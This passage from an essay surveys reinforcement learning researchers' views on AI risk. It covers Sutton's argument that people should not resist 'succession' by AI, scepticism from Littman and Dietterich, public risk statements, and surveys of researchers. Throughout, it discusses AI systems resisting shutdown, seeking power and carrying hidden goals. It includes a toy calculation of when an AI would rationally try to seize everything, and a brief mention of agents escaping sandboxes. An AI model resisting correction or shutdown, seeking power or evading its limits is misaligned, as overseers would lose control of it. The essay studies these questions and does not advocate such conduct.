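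Sutton defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody forced them. He wrote that many people at the conference were trying to make slavery work, and that super-intelligent slaves would become super-intelligent adversaries. He recommended legal, political and social mechanisms for living with AIs that people don't control, and told his audience to "lose your sense of entitlement" and include AIs in their circle of empathy.

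Alignment researchers have a good reply to Sutton based on his own definition of a slave. An AI that wants to do what people ask is not working against its will, so it doesn't meet that definition. He is right that coercing a capable agent with conflicting goals is dangerous, but that danger is the main reason to try to avoid the conflict.

He did consider the worst case. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he asked in a 2015 talk whether it would be so bad, if everything failed and AI killed everyone, that humans were not the final form of intelligent life. In the abstract of a lecture in Vancouver the next year, *The Future of AI* (2016), he was more guarded. He asked whether the excitement was all "hyperbole and fear mongering" or reflected real scientific advances, and wrote that superintelligence was not imminent but might well arrive within our lifetimes. Amii's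 *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022) describes his aim as understanding intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" beings of greater intelligence. (Amii is the Alberta institute where he is chief scientific advisor.)

Sutton made his bluntest statements in 2023. That July he gave a keynote called "AI Succession", and Jacobin quotes him as saying the same month that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He also told the magazine's reporter that biological extinction was not the point, because the light of humanity could go on "without meat humans".

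In 2025, after he and Barto won the Turing Award, Sutton turned his criticism mainly to centralised control. In a joint interview with the Associated Press, he called worries about AI's threat to humanity overblown, though Barto disagreed (O'Brien, *As machines pick up adaptive behaviour*). In Singapore that June, he said that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control" (NUS News, *Experience beats knowledge*, 2025). He argued that a central authority might abuse its power and become authoritarian, or slow everything down, and that it would stifle cooperation, which he called the source of all that is good in the world.

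He put the case more aggressively in Shanghai in September. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes him as saying that fear of AI is "stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it". He also presented the four steps there as principles of realistic forecasting. Some organisations do benefit from public fear, and others from public confidence, but who benefits is not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

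In February 2026, Sutton repeated the main points at IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles. In the abstract, *The future of AI* (2026), he urged people to avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and to embrace AI with courage and pride. The Tech's report on his MIT lecture in May covers only his plans for building a superintelligent agent, probably because that was the lecture's subject and not because he had changed his mind. When he presented the same design at the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference, he began by saying that superintelligent agents were coming and would be good for the world, according to notes by the blogger galtay.

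His forecast has therefore changed little over eleven years, though he has become more confident. His 90% estimate in 2015 applied only to the creation of human-level AI, while in 2025 he told Patel that all four steps seemed "clear and sure to happen". His account of the danger has changed more. In 2015, he described sharing power with AI as a hard problem that needed new laws and institutions. By June 2025, he was calling the development of AI an "unalloyed good", and the main threat he described was people who wanted to control it.

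### Does inevitable mean good?

Although Sutton considers succession inevitable, he told Patel that it could turn out well or badly, and that he was trying to be realistic and ask how people should feel about it. But if it could go either way, we have more reason to try to influence the outcome. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Sutton about steering towards good futures, but disagreed that AI dominance is the only option or that humans will always be unable to coordinate.

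Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable is also doubtful, because he is trying to preserve one of the conditions it depends on. His argument assumes that no authority can speak for humanity, and he tells audiences to resist creating one. If succession were certain, his campaign would make no difference. According to Rifat, participants at the Toronto session agreed that technological progress can look inevitable when it isn't, and that individual decisions can matter.

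Landymore quotes Sutton as saying that humanity's end would be acceptable if people really were "holding the universe back" from being the best it could be. A separate problem with this view is that it requires a standard for judging universes that doesn't depend on what humans value. Sutton had asked Patel whether any universal values exist, and if none do, it's hard to see why a universe without people would be better. Landymore similarly objects that this view treats humanity as expendable but assumes that intelligent beings have an important role in the cosmos.

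### Can cooperation survive if one agent outgrows the rest?

If the most intelligent agents gain power over people, the same process should give the most intelligent AI power over other AIs. This could create the kind of central authority Sutton warns against, but with no human in charge.

Sutton's nearest answer concerns what he calls corruption. He told Patel that an AI might send copies of itself around the world to learn and then absorb what they found. This could make it more and more powerful, but the returning copies might carry viruses or "hidden goals" that took over the original. An AI guarding against this would have to grow more cautiously, which might leave room for rivals. The argument shows that Sutton takes hidden goals seriously, at least as a danger to AIs. People who let AIs run their companies or governments would face much the same danger.

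In Singapore he gave another answer, that people should change the world AIs live in so that it is rational for AIs to cooperate. This can work while people and AIs need each other. Suppose an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 earns a reward of 1 per step by trading with people, for a return of 100. If it tried to seize everything, success would bring 1.5 per step, a return of 150, and failure would bring nothing. With a 10% chance of success, an attempt is worth only 15, so the AI does much better by trading. With a 90% chance, the attempt is worth 135, and trading is no longer rational. If the AI could earn only 0.8 per step without people, trading would be better at any chance of success. But Sutton expects people to become less important, so neither the AI's low chance of success nor its need for people looks like a permanent safeguard.

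Steven Byrnes makes this objection with a historical example in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Europeans could have profited from peaceful trade with Native Americans, but they profited more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had. Byrnes was answering a talk in which Sutton asked why people already worry about AIs that "don't even exist yet", and suggested that they were treating AIs as a hostile "other". But if AIs become the stronger side, their attitude to people will matter more than people's attitude to them. The Europeans arguably did the damage by treating other people as alien, but they were the stronger side, and Native Americans who were generous to them often suffered for it.

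Byrnes proposes building AIs that care about people. He notes that working adults could take everything from their pets and retired parents, but most don't because they like having them around. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas was more optimistic, saying in Toronto that history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That is hard to accept, because people wiped out the dodo and the moa without hating either.

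Byrnes also accuses Sutton of offering a false choice between building superintelligence as fast as possible and living under a permanent global dictatorship. He thinks this may explain how Sutton can expect human extinction without favouring it. On this reading, Sutton thinks extinction would be bad but prefers risking it to living under the dictatorship. Sutton's worry about concentrated power is reasonable, and some safety proposals would concentrate it, but others would not. For example, a company can train its own agents to accept being switched off, or look for a reward function that makes them care about people, without any world authority telling it to.

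### Is the change voluntary?

Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called a very important point. This is hard to reconcile with his view that succession is inevitable, because people who would refuse succession cannot prevent it. The two are compatible only if "voluntary" applies to each separate decision. In the fund example, every client freely chooses a manager, but even a client who stays with a human manager for all 70 years ends up in an economy that nobody chose, in which AIs manage half the capital.

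Sutton could say that most people have never had much control over such things, as he did when Patel brought up the Nazis. He also thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, and suggested that people concentrate on their families and their own goals, which they can control much better than the future of the universe. That advice is sensible as long as families keep control over their own lives, which succession doesn't guarantee. If people have a right to refuse on their own behalf, some institution has to protect that right against agents more capable than they are. In his 2015 slides, Sutton called for legal and political mechanisms that might do this, but he didn't say what they would be.

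## Where do other leading reinforcement learning researchers stand?

Other leading RL researchers range from those who dismiss an AI takeover as science fiction to those who rank the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Few of their public statements address instrumental convergence itself. The sceptics mostly argue against a sudden explosion of machine intelligence, while many of the worried have signed short statements that don't explain why AI would be dangerous. Barto and Sutton, who wrote the field's standard textbook, also disagree. Barto signed two public warnings in 2023, while Sutton thinks people should not resist succession by AI.

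### Is the danger too far off to work on?

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University who works mainly on RL, has made this sceptical case several times. In an early LessWrong interview, *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, he called RL a key technology for human-level AI, but saw only a 1% chance that a human-level AI with a fast internet connection would become superhuman in under five years. He also thought nobody could prove that an AI was friendly, since people haven't managed to prove it about each other.

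In January 2015, after an open letter on AI risk had produced alarming headlines, Littman wrote *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future* for Live Science. He called a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy people "purely science fiction". He disputed the middle step of Bostrom's story, in which a human-level program rapidly improves itself. He argued that building faster computers takes factories and money as well as clever designs, and that physics limits how fast a transistor can switch.

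He also argued that most problems we associate with intelligence are too hard for any fast program to solve exactly. For example, if a program has to try every combination of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices. People avoid this problem by using simplified mental models, which give less accurate answers.

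A machine can use simplified models too. AlphaGo beat the best human players without solving Go exactly, and an agent doesn't need an exact simulation of the world to keep itself switched on. Littman's argument is reasonable against unlimited self-improvement, but instrumental convergence doesn't depend on that. The can-collecting robot recharges its battery without improving itself. His point about factories may even support the case for instrumental convergence, because an agent that needs real-world resources to get more computing power has a reason to acquire them.

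Two years later, Littman explained his position to a blogger who was assessing the risk from superintelligence. According to *Conversation with Michael Littman* (jefftk, 2017), he expected machines to match human intelligence eventually, but only after many more breakthroughs. He didn't think deep neural networks and RL could reach that level without new ideas about how intelligence works. Deep learning had turned out to be more brittle than he expected, and the results he tried to replicate often depended on many settings being in just the right range. Since nobody knew what a human-level system would look like, he thought nobody could do productive work on its risks yet.

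The forecast has not held up well. Matt Riemer, a research engineer at IBM, told Brodsky in *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future* that RL had become the most prominent way to train language models to reason, and that those models supplied the knowledge of the world that RL had lacked. Researchers can now study capable agents directly instead of having to guess what they might look like.

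Littman's other, better complaint to jefftk was that people working on AI risk were making mutually consistent deductions that nobody had tested against the world, so there was no way to tell whether they were making progress. Later that year, DeepMind published gridworlds that began to address this by turning some of the deductions into experiments.

Timing is also a separate question from whether the argument is correct. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* made this point in reply to Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had used a survey of his colleagues' opinions against Bostrom. It argued that if superintelligence is distant, we have more time to prepare, but that this doesn't answer Bostrom's explanation of why it would be dangerous. Littman's view, however, did not rest only on timing. When jefftk asked him to suppose that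 existing methods would be enough, he still doubted that loss of control would be among the most urgent problems, though he found the supposition hard to take seriously and wasn't sure what he would think.

### Do present harms matter more?

In his 2015 article, Littman wanted researchers to concentrate on trading algorithms that could crash the economy, power grids that could overreact to fluctuations, and biases that keep minorities out of the technology industry. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), similarly said in a press release from the university that the most realistic dangers were mistakes, breakdowns and cyber attacks. Dietterich has worked across machine learning, but RL researchers know him for a method of dividing a task into smaller ones that an agent can learn separately.

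Peter Stone, an RL and robotics researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, went further and supported a pause in AI development for such reasons. WIRED's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023) reports that he signed the pause letter although he was not personally worried about existential dangers. He thought companies were moving too quickly and should learn how people use and misuse one model before racing to build the next.

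These statements are about priorities and don't address whether an agent would have reason to gain resources or avoid shutdown. One reply is that society can work on both kinds of risk, as Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said in the organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The press release lists malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks.

Another reply is that present and future harms may have the same cause. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, social-media algorithms that maximise clicks are an early case of a badly specified objective. Littman partly agrees. He told jefftk that getting better at specifying what people care about was a great research problem, and that he was working on it because the results would be useful now, but he didn't believe they would help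 with the long-term risk.

A researcher who doubts instrumental convergence and one who worries about it could work on the same reward-learning project for different reasons. Their interests overlap less on shutdown and resource acquisition, because a researcher could spend a whole career on biased data or unstable power grids without having to ask whether an agent would resist being switched off.

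### Is exploration the real danger?

An RL agent learns by trying things, and in the physical world some of them will go wrong. Riemer told Brodsky that exploration was both RL's biggest selling point and its biggest limitation in practice, because an exploring agent can behave unpredictably. In the same article, Barto gave the example of a robot that makes an error, falls and is damaged.

They were describing an agent that doesn't yet know what its actions will do, whereas the agents in Russell's and Omohundro's examples are dangerous because they know what their actions will do. Training in a simulation protects people from an agent's early mistakes, but it doesn't remove any reasons a competent agent has to resist being stopped.

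Limiting exploration could reduce both dangers by keeping an agent from discovering its off switch. This protection is weaker for an agent built on a language model, which can know from text what an off switch does before it takes its first action. Riemer presented such knowledge as a benefit because it lets an agent explore more logically. It could also let the agent directly choose an action that a random explorer would almost never find.

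### Can engineers simply limit an AI's resources?

Dietterich's essay for the website Edge comes closest to addressing instrumental convergence. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, argued that no explosion will happen by accident, because it requires a system that can repeat four steps:

1. Run experiments on the world.
2. Discover simplifying structures that make hard problems manageable.
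3. Design new computers and algorithms that use those discoveries.
4. Give the new systems autonomy and resources, so that they can do the same.

Like Littman, he thought hard computational problems stand in the way, but he drew a different conclusion. He thought step 2 could get round them, and that few engineers would claim their research has reached its limits. He considered regulating step 3 but expected the rules to be hard to enforce. He concluded that the danger lies in step 4, and that people must not give "autonomy to systems that we do not understand" and can't control.

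A calculation shows why limiting resources could work. Suppose only one new system in a hundred works. If each working system gets enough computing power to build 50 others, it leaves half a working successor on average, and the chain dies out. With enough to build 200, it leaves two, and the number of working systems doubles each generation. But the safe limit depends on the success rate. If better designs raise that rate to 3%, a system that can build 50 others leaves 1.5 working successors on average, and the chain can grow.

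Dietterich thought such limits were easy to impose, since engineers routinely restrict the resources of new devices and algorithms during testing. He knew the objection that a "devious" system might persuade people to give it more, but he thought this scenario belonged more to science fiction than to engineering.

Dietterich's essay treats resources as something people grant, while Omohundro and Bostrom expected a capable agent to have its own reasons to get more. If they are right, limiting an agent's resources is harder than restricting a passive device, because the agent benefits from getting around the limit. Limits set for testing also don't last, because companies want customers to connect finished agents to their browsers and other tools. Limiting resources is a sensible remedy, but the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes, counts against Dietterich's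 view that it is easy in practice.

### Can designers put the safeguards in the reward?

Barto was more cautious than reassuring when he spoke to Brodsky after winning the Turing Award with Sutton. He called alignment "a non-trivial problem". He hoped that RL could lead an AI to adopt its users' values, but added, "I don't have a prescription for it." He also said that designers must specify rewards carefully so that a system doesn't do something "really unexpected and possibly problematic".

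This is a warning about bad rewards, not about the means that agents with different rewards might share. Barto was also interested in giving an agent several rewards at once, as Vamplew and colleagues recommend, but he compared this to how parts of the brain may receive different signals and did not present it as a safeguard. He doubted that human-level intelligence was a useful goal for AI research.

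The usual reply, found in IEEE Spectrum, is that people can't specify an objective completely and correctly. Barto's own comparison with evolution supports this. He noted that human reward functions come from mechanisms that evolved over millions of years, and no designer will have that long for trial and error.

### What do signatures show?

Many other well-known RL researchers have put their names to short public statements about AI risk. There have been four main ones since 2015.

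- **The 2015 open letter.** CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) dates it to 11 January. The names below are among the prominent signatories in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).
- **The pause letter.** The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came out on 22 March 2023.
- **The extinction statement.** The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed in May 2023.
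- **The superintelligence statement.** The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* came out on 22 October 2025.

| Statement | What it asks for | RL researchers among the signatories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open letter (2015) | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Thomas Dietterich, Leslie Kaelbling, Shane Legg, Laurent Orseau, Tom Schaul |
| Pause letter (2023) | At least six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Andrew Barto, Scott Niekum |
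| Extinction statement (2023) | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Andrew Barto, Jeff Clune, Anca Dragan, Jakob Foerster, Shane Legg, Joel Leibo, Jan Leike, Timothy Lillicrap, Scott Niekum, Tom Schaul, John Schulman, David Silver, Prasad Tadepalli, Philip Thomas |
| Superintelligence statement (2025) | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it | Stuart Russell, a borderline case |

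Signing the 2015 letter is the weakest evidence of what a researcher feared, because the letter asked only for research. Bostrom, LeCun and Etzioni all signed it. *AI Magazine* printed it under the names of Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), yet in the same year Dietterich was saying that the realistic risks were ordinary mistakes and cyber attacks. Littman, who had written an influential early survey of RL with Kaelbling, criticised the letter. He accepted that many colleagues had signed to show that avoiding pitfalls matters, but objected that phrases such as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" led journalists to think that researchers feared losing control.

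The pause letter comes closest to instrumental convergence with its question about whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and a footnote citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and the paper on reward tampering by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne. But someone can sign a letter without accepting its footnotes, as Stone's case shows. Barto's signature is therefore good evidence that he wanted companies to slow down, but much weaker evidence that he thought agents would seek power.

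The extinction statement has the most impressive list of RL signatories, and the Center for AI Safety highlighted Barto as a textbook author and Silver as a scientist behind AlphaGo. The organisation confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so the names are reliable. But the statement is a single 22-word sentence that gives no cause for the risk. A signatory might be thinking of an agent that resists shutdown or of terrorists using AI to design a virus. Silver's signature is consistent with the short passage on risk that he wrote with Sutton two years later.

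The signatures are also less independent than the length of the list suggests. Silver, Legg, Leibo, Lillicrap and Schaul all worked at Google DeepMind, whose chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also signed. Schulman and Leike worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, signed too. Barto, Niekum and Thomas were at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. This doesn't make their concern insincere, but signing was easier for people whose employers and close colleagues agreed. Meta's leaders, by contrast, had not signed when the Center for AI Safety announced the statement.

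In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the 2025 statement, places it between the extinction statement and the pause letter, both from 2023. It asks for more than the extinction statement, which set a priority without recommending any policy, but unlike the pause letter, it would let companies keep building ordinary AI. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the announcement of the statement, features Russell, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among AI scientists. In it, Russell says the statement isn't a ban in the usual sense and only asks for adequate safety measures. An RL researcher could agree with the extinction statement and still refuse to sign the 2025 one, because it would stop the field's most ambitious work until other scientists and the public were satisfied.

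### Researchers who have worked on the problem

Several signatories' technical papers are better evidence of their views than their signatures. Dragan worked on the off-switch game, Tadepalli on the power-seeking theorems, Legg and Leike on the gridworlds, and Clune on the Uber paper about the dangers of open-ended search. All four papers deal directly with shutdown, power or Bostrom's wider argument, none of which the extinction statement mentions.

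Schulman's record is less clear on this point. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose five problems don't depend on instrumental convergence. His work on that paper and his signature show that he cares about AI safety, but not that he expects agents with different goals to seek the same means.

Pieter Abbeel, a leading researcher in robot learning, also worked on the off-switch game. In May 2024, the University of Oxford (2024) listed him, Clune and Dragan among the notable researchers who wrote an expert paper on AI risks.

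These researchers did not all come to safety from mainstream RL. Legg and Leike were both doctoral students of Marcus Hutter, the theorist behind AIXI. Leike worked on gridworlds at DeepMind, and by 2023 he was leading OpenAI's alignment team. That move continued an existing interest, so it is weak evidence that RL researchers in general were changing their minds.

Niekum is better evidence of a change within the field. He did his doctorate under Barto and worked on robots that learn from demonstrations. According to Michigan Public (2023), by the time he signed the extinction statement he headed a laboratory called Safe, Confident, and Aligned Learning + Robotics. The name combines alignment with a much older concern in robotics about how confident to be that a learned policy will work. Such a laboratory can study unsafe behaviour without first deciding whether instrumental convergence will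 lead to catastrophe.

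## What do surveys and interviews find?

Machine-learning researchers disagree about whether a capable AI would resist shutdown, and RL researchers seem to be about as divided as the rest. The evidence about RL researchers comes from one set of interviews with fewer than 20 of them. Larger surveys have covered thousands of AI researchers, but most of their questions are about extinction or worries in general, and the answers depend heavily on the wording.

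### What researchers told Vael Gates

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about risks from advanced AI. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The other five came from personal recommendations. Gates (2022) wrote in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that these five were generally more senior and had thought an unusual amount about alignment. Michael Littman was one of two interviewees who let Gates publish their transcripts under their own names. Most of the others were earlier in their careers than Littman. The interviewees included 38 doctoral students and only three full professors, so the results describe the field's ordinary researchers better than its leaders.

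Gates asked interviewees what they thought of the argument that "highly intelligent systems will have an incentive" to keep people from shutting them off or limiting their pursuit of their goals, "and this is dangerous". Gates illustrated this with an AI chief executive that notices its plans are failing because people keep shutting it down. If its plans need human approval and people want a one-page memo, it can leave out whatever might make them refuse. Gates said that nobody had given this AI a survival instinct, so the question is a fair plain-language version of instrumental convergence, at least for shutdown.

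Of the 91 researchers who gave a usable answer, 55 (60%) called the argument valid at some point in the conversation and 51 (56%) called it invalid, so at least 15 must have said both. Another 6 gave no usable answer. The analysis counted anyone who ever said "valid" as accepting the argument, but counting anyone who ever said "invalid" as rejecting it would have produced a majority against it. Many of these researchers were thinking the question through for the first time, and the group is better described as divided than as mostly accepting or mostly rejecting the argument.

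The two most common reasons for rejecting the argument were that designers would not give an AI an objective that led to this behaviour, and that people or other AI systems monitoring it would stop it. LeCun had given both reasons in 2019. The second is compatible with instrumental convergence, because someone can think an AI would have a reason to avoid shutdown and still expect its overseers to prevent any harm. Gates asked about the incentive and the danger together, so a researcher who accepted the incentive but doubted the danger had to reject the whole argument or qualify the answer. The 36 rejections therefore probably overstate how many people doubted the incentive itself.

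Other features of the interviews may have pushed the answers the other way. Gates paid the interviewees, at least in the 11 interviews released first, and wanted to change minds as well as record opinions. Gates compared the work to therapy, "which is also about changing beliefs and behaviors", and thought that being noticeably friendly had helped. A doctoral student might concede out of politeness that such an argument has a point. A colleague sorted most of the answers into categories, with occasional corrections from Gates. The colleague could see everything else each person had said, and nobody systematically checked the results.

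### How RL researchers compared

Gates's team identified each person's field in two ways, by asking during the interview and by looking at websites and Google Scholar profiles. A person could belong to several fields. The table uses the fields found online, except in the row for people who described their own work as RL.

| Field | People | Rejected the shutdown argument | Rejected the alignment argument |
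| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All who answered | 91 (95 on alignment) | 40% | 42% |
| RL, from profiles | 19 | 42% | 30% |
| RL, self-described | 16 | 38% | 31% |
| Robotics | 8 | 50% | 38% |
| Computer vision | 19 | 47% | 57% |
| Language processing | 11 | 45% | 58% |
| Deep learning | 25 | 32% | 35% |
| Safety, privacy, fairness and related | 17 | 29% | 18% |

The alignment argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. RL researchers were about as receptive as average to the shutdown argument and more receptive than average to the alignment argument. This makes sense because anyone who has trained RL agents has probably seen one score well in a way nobody intended. Far fewer have probably trained an agent that could reach its own off switch. Robotics researchers, who face similar problems, also accepted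 the alignment argument more readily than the shutdown argument.

The groups are too small to support much more than this. Eight of the 19 RL researchers rejected the shutdown argument, and one different answer would have moved that share by five percentage points. Even if the 19 were a random sample, the true share among RL researchers could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 64%. Chance could also explain the gap on alignment. The interviews are reasonable evidence against the idea that almost all RL researchers dismiss instrumental convergence, or that almost all accept it, but they can't show whether RL researchers are slightly more sceptical than their colleagues.

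People who expected AI to reach human-level generality eventually were more likely to accept the shutdown argument, though the correlation was modest.

Researchers who accepted the argument usually did not go on to work on it. Gates's team contacted most of the interviewees again five to six months later. Of the 82 who replied, 42 said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said they had done something new at work because of it. Only about 11% of those who had accepted the shutdown argument were among the 12, a lower share than among the rest. None of the 12 had told Gates that they were interested in alignment research. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that agreement in an interview is not a reliable sign that the field's research will change.

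### Have researchers heard of instrumental convergence?

Gates explained the argument to the interviewees before asking about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, instead asked AI experts whether they knew the term "instrumental convergence". He invited 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

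Of the respondents, 21% said they knew instrumental convergence "well" or "fairly well". His abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it. A table in the same paper puts 63% in a combined category for people who had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, and the true share who had heard of it is probably higher, since the combined category includes people who recognised only the name. Among academics, 70% fell into that category, compared with 30% for the AI alignment problem.

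Far more people accepted something like the idea than knew its name. When Field asked whether "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AIs, 51% agreed. He lists this as a point of consensus, though elsewhere in the paper he more accurately lists it as a disagreement. The statement also differs somewhat from instrumental convergence. Russell's coffee robot has no survival drive, so someone convinced by that example might well disagree with the statement. Someone who thinks, as Bengio does, that language models pick up self-preservation from human text might agree for a reason unrelated to instrumental convergence.

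The differences between groups are more informative. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
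| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the others to expect self-preservation drives. They differed from the others much more on whether people could still switch the AI off and whether the result would be a catastrophe. One would expect this pattern if the disagreement were mainly about the catastrophe claim, as Gates's interviews also suggest. But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. The industry researchers' averages fit a group of 14.

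Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the safety literature. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

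His own experiment gives the suggestion little support. Each participant read one of four short texts, which included a passage by Russell on alignment and, as a baseline, a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. Their opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. A short passage may be too little to change anyone's mind, but Gates's interviews raise a similar doubt. RL researchers were more likely than other interviewees to have heard of AI alignment, yet they accepted the shutdown argument at about the average rate. Among all interviewees, those who had heard of alignment accepted the argument more often, so familiarity may matter somewhat, but it doesn't seem to explain RL researchers' views.

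In the largest survey on this question, 55% of the AI researchers who responded thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

### Is it 3% or 50%?

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 15% of those contacted took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 respondents. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

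In summer 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers, in an open-ended question, what one thing worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The survey had 4,260 respondents, of whom 3,718 answered this question.

The same person could give both of these seemingly contradictory answers. Someone might put the chance of extinction over the coming centuries at 10% and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. The London team's RAI UK article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers "Our survey suggests not". That conclusion is too strong, because the open question gave people no opportunity to mention their second-biggest worry.

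The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories, which the team later reduced to 51. With so many categories, even the most common worry, malicious use, reached only 10.6%. The team counted answers about a rogue AI taking over as existential risk (3.4%), worries about whether AI would stay aligned with human interests as "alignment and control" (4.0%), and worries about people gradually losing their agency as "disempowerment" (1.0%). All three are relevant to instrumental convergence, and together they make up at most 8.4%, which is a small minority but not far below the top category.

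Grace and colleagues had the opposite problem, since they raised extinction themselves and asked for a probability. They gave different respondents different versions of the question.

| What might cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
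| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

These answers are inconsistent. Extinction through losing control of an advanced AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so the outcome in the last row can't be more probable than the one in the first, yet its median is twice as high. The same inconsistency had appeared a year earlier. Naming a particular mechanism seems to make the outcome easier to imagine, which is a reason not to treat 5% or 10% as a measurement of anyone's settled opinion.

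The effect was even larger in a study of college graduates that Grace and colleagues cite. The graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues thought AI researchers were less susceptible to this, partly because those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. That is only partly reassuring, because people who think the risk is large are also more likely to keep thinking about it.

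Critics objected to the wording and the choice of respondents. Thomas Dietterich thought many of the questions came from the perspective of someone already worried about existential risk. He also pointed out that some questions asked researchers to assume that machines will one day outdo people at every task, which not all researchers believe. This criticism is fair for the question about the long-run effects of such machines, where the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. It doesn't apply to the three questions in the table, which made no such assumption and produced similar or higher medians. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face complained that the survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Including them would have made the sample more representative of everyone who studies AI, but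 would not have revealed more about RL researchers.

O'Donovan and colleagues also criticised the survey for treating researchers as forecasters and noted that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. But they themselves want policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks", and they present the 3% as a correction to the AI safety movement. Each team asked the kind of question that suited its view, and I expect a neutral question would give a result between the two.

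### Do they expect AI to seek power?

The AI Impacts survey included one question much closer to instrumental convergence. Grace and colleagues asked roughly 650 researchers how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance" (40–60%). By contrast, 82% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals.

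Gates's RL researchers showed a similar contrast, finding it easier to believe that an AI would miss its designers' intentions than that it would resist shutdown. The low figure for power is particularly striking because a single power-seeking system would have made the statement true. But the question doesn't distinguish people who think an AI would have no reason to seek power from those who think its developers will train the tendency out, so someone could accept the usefulness claim and still give a low answer.

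Researchers took seriously the more general problem of specifying objectives. After reading a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for and not what they want, 54% of respondents in 2023 called the problem very important or one of the most important in the field. They did not generally think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems. In the 2016 round of the survey, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 63% thought it was less valuable. The share who considered the problem harder than others in AI rose from 33% in 2016 to 57% in 2023, although the later survey drew on more conferences.

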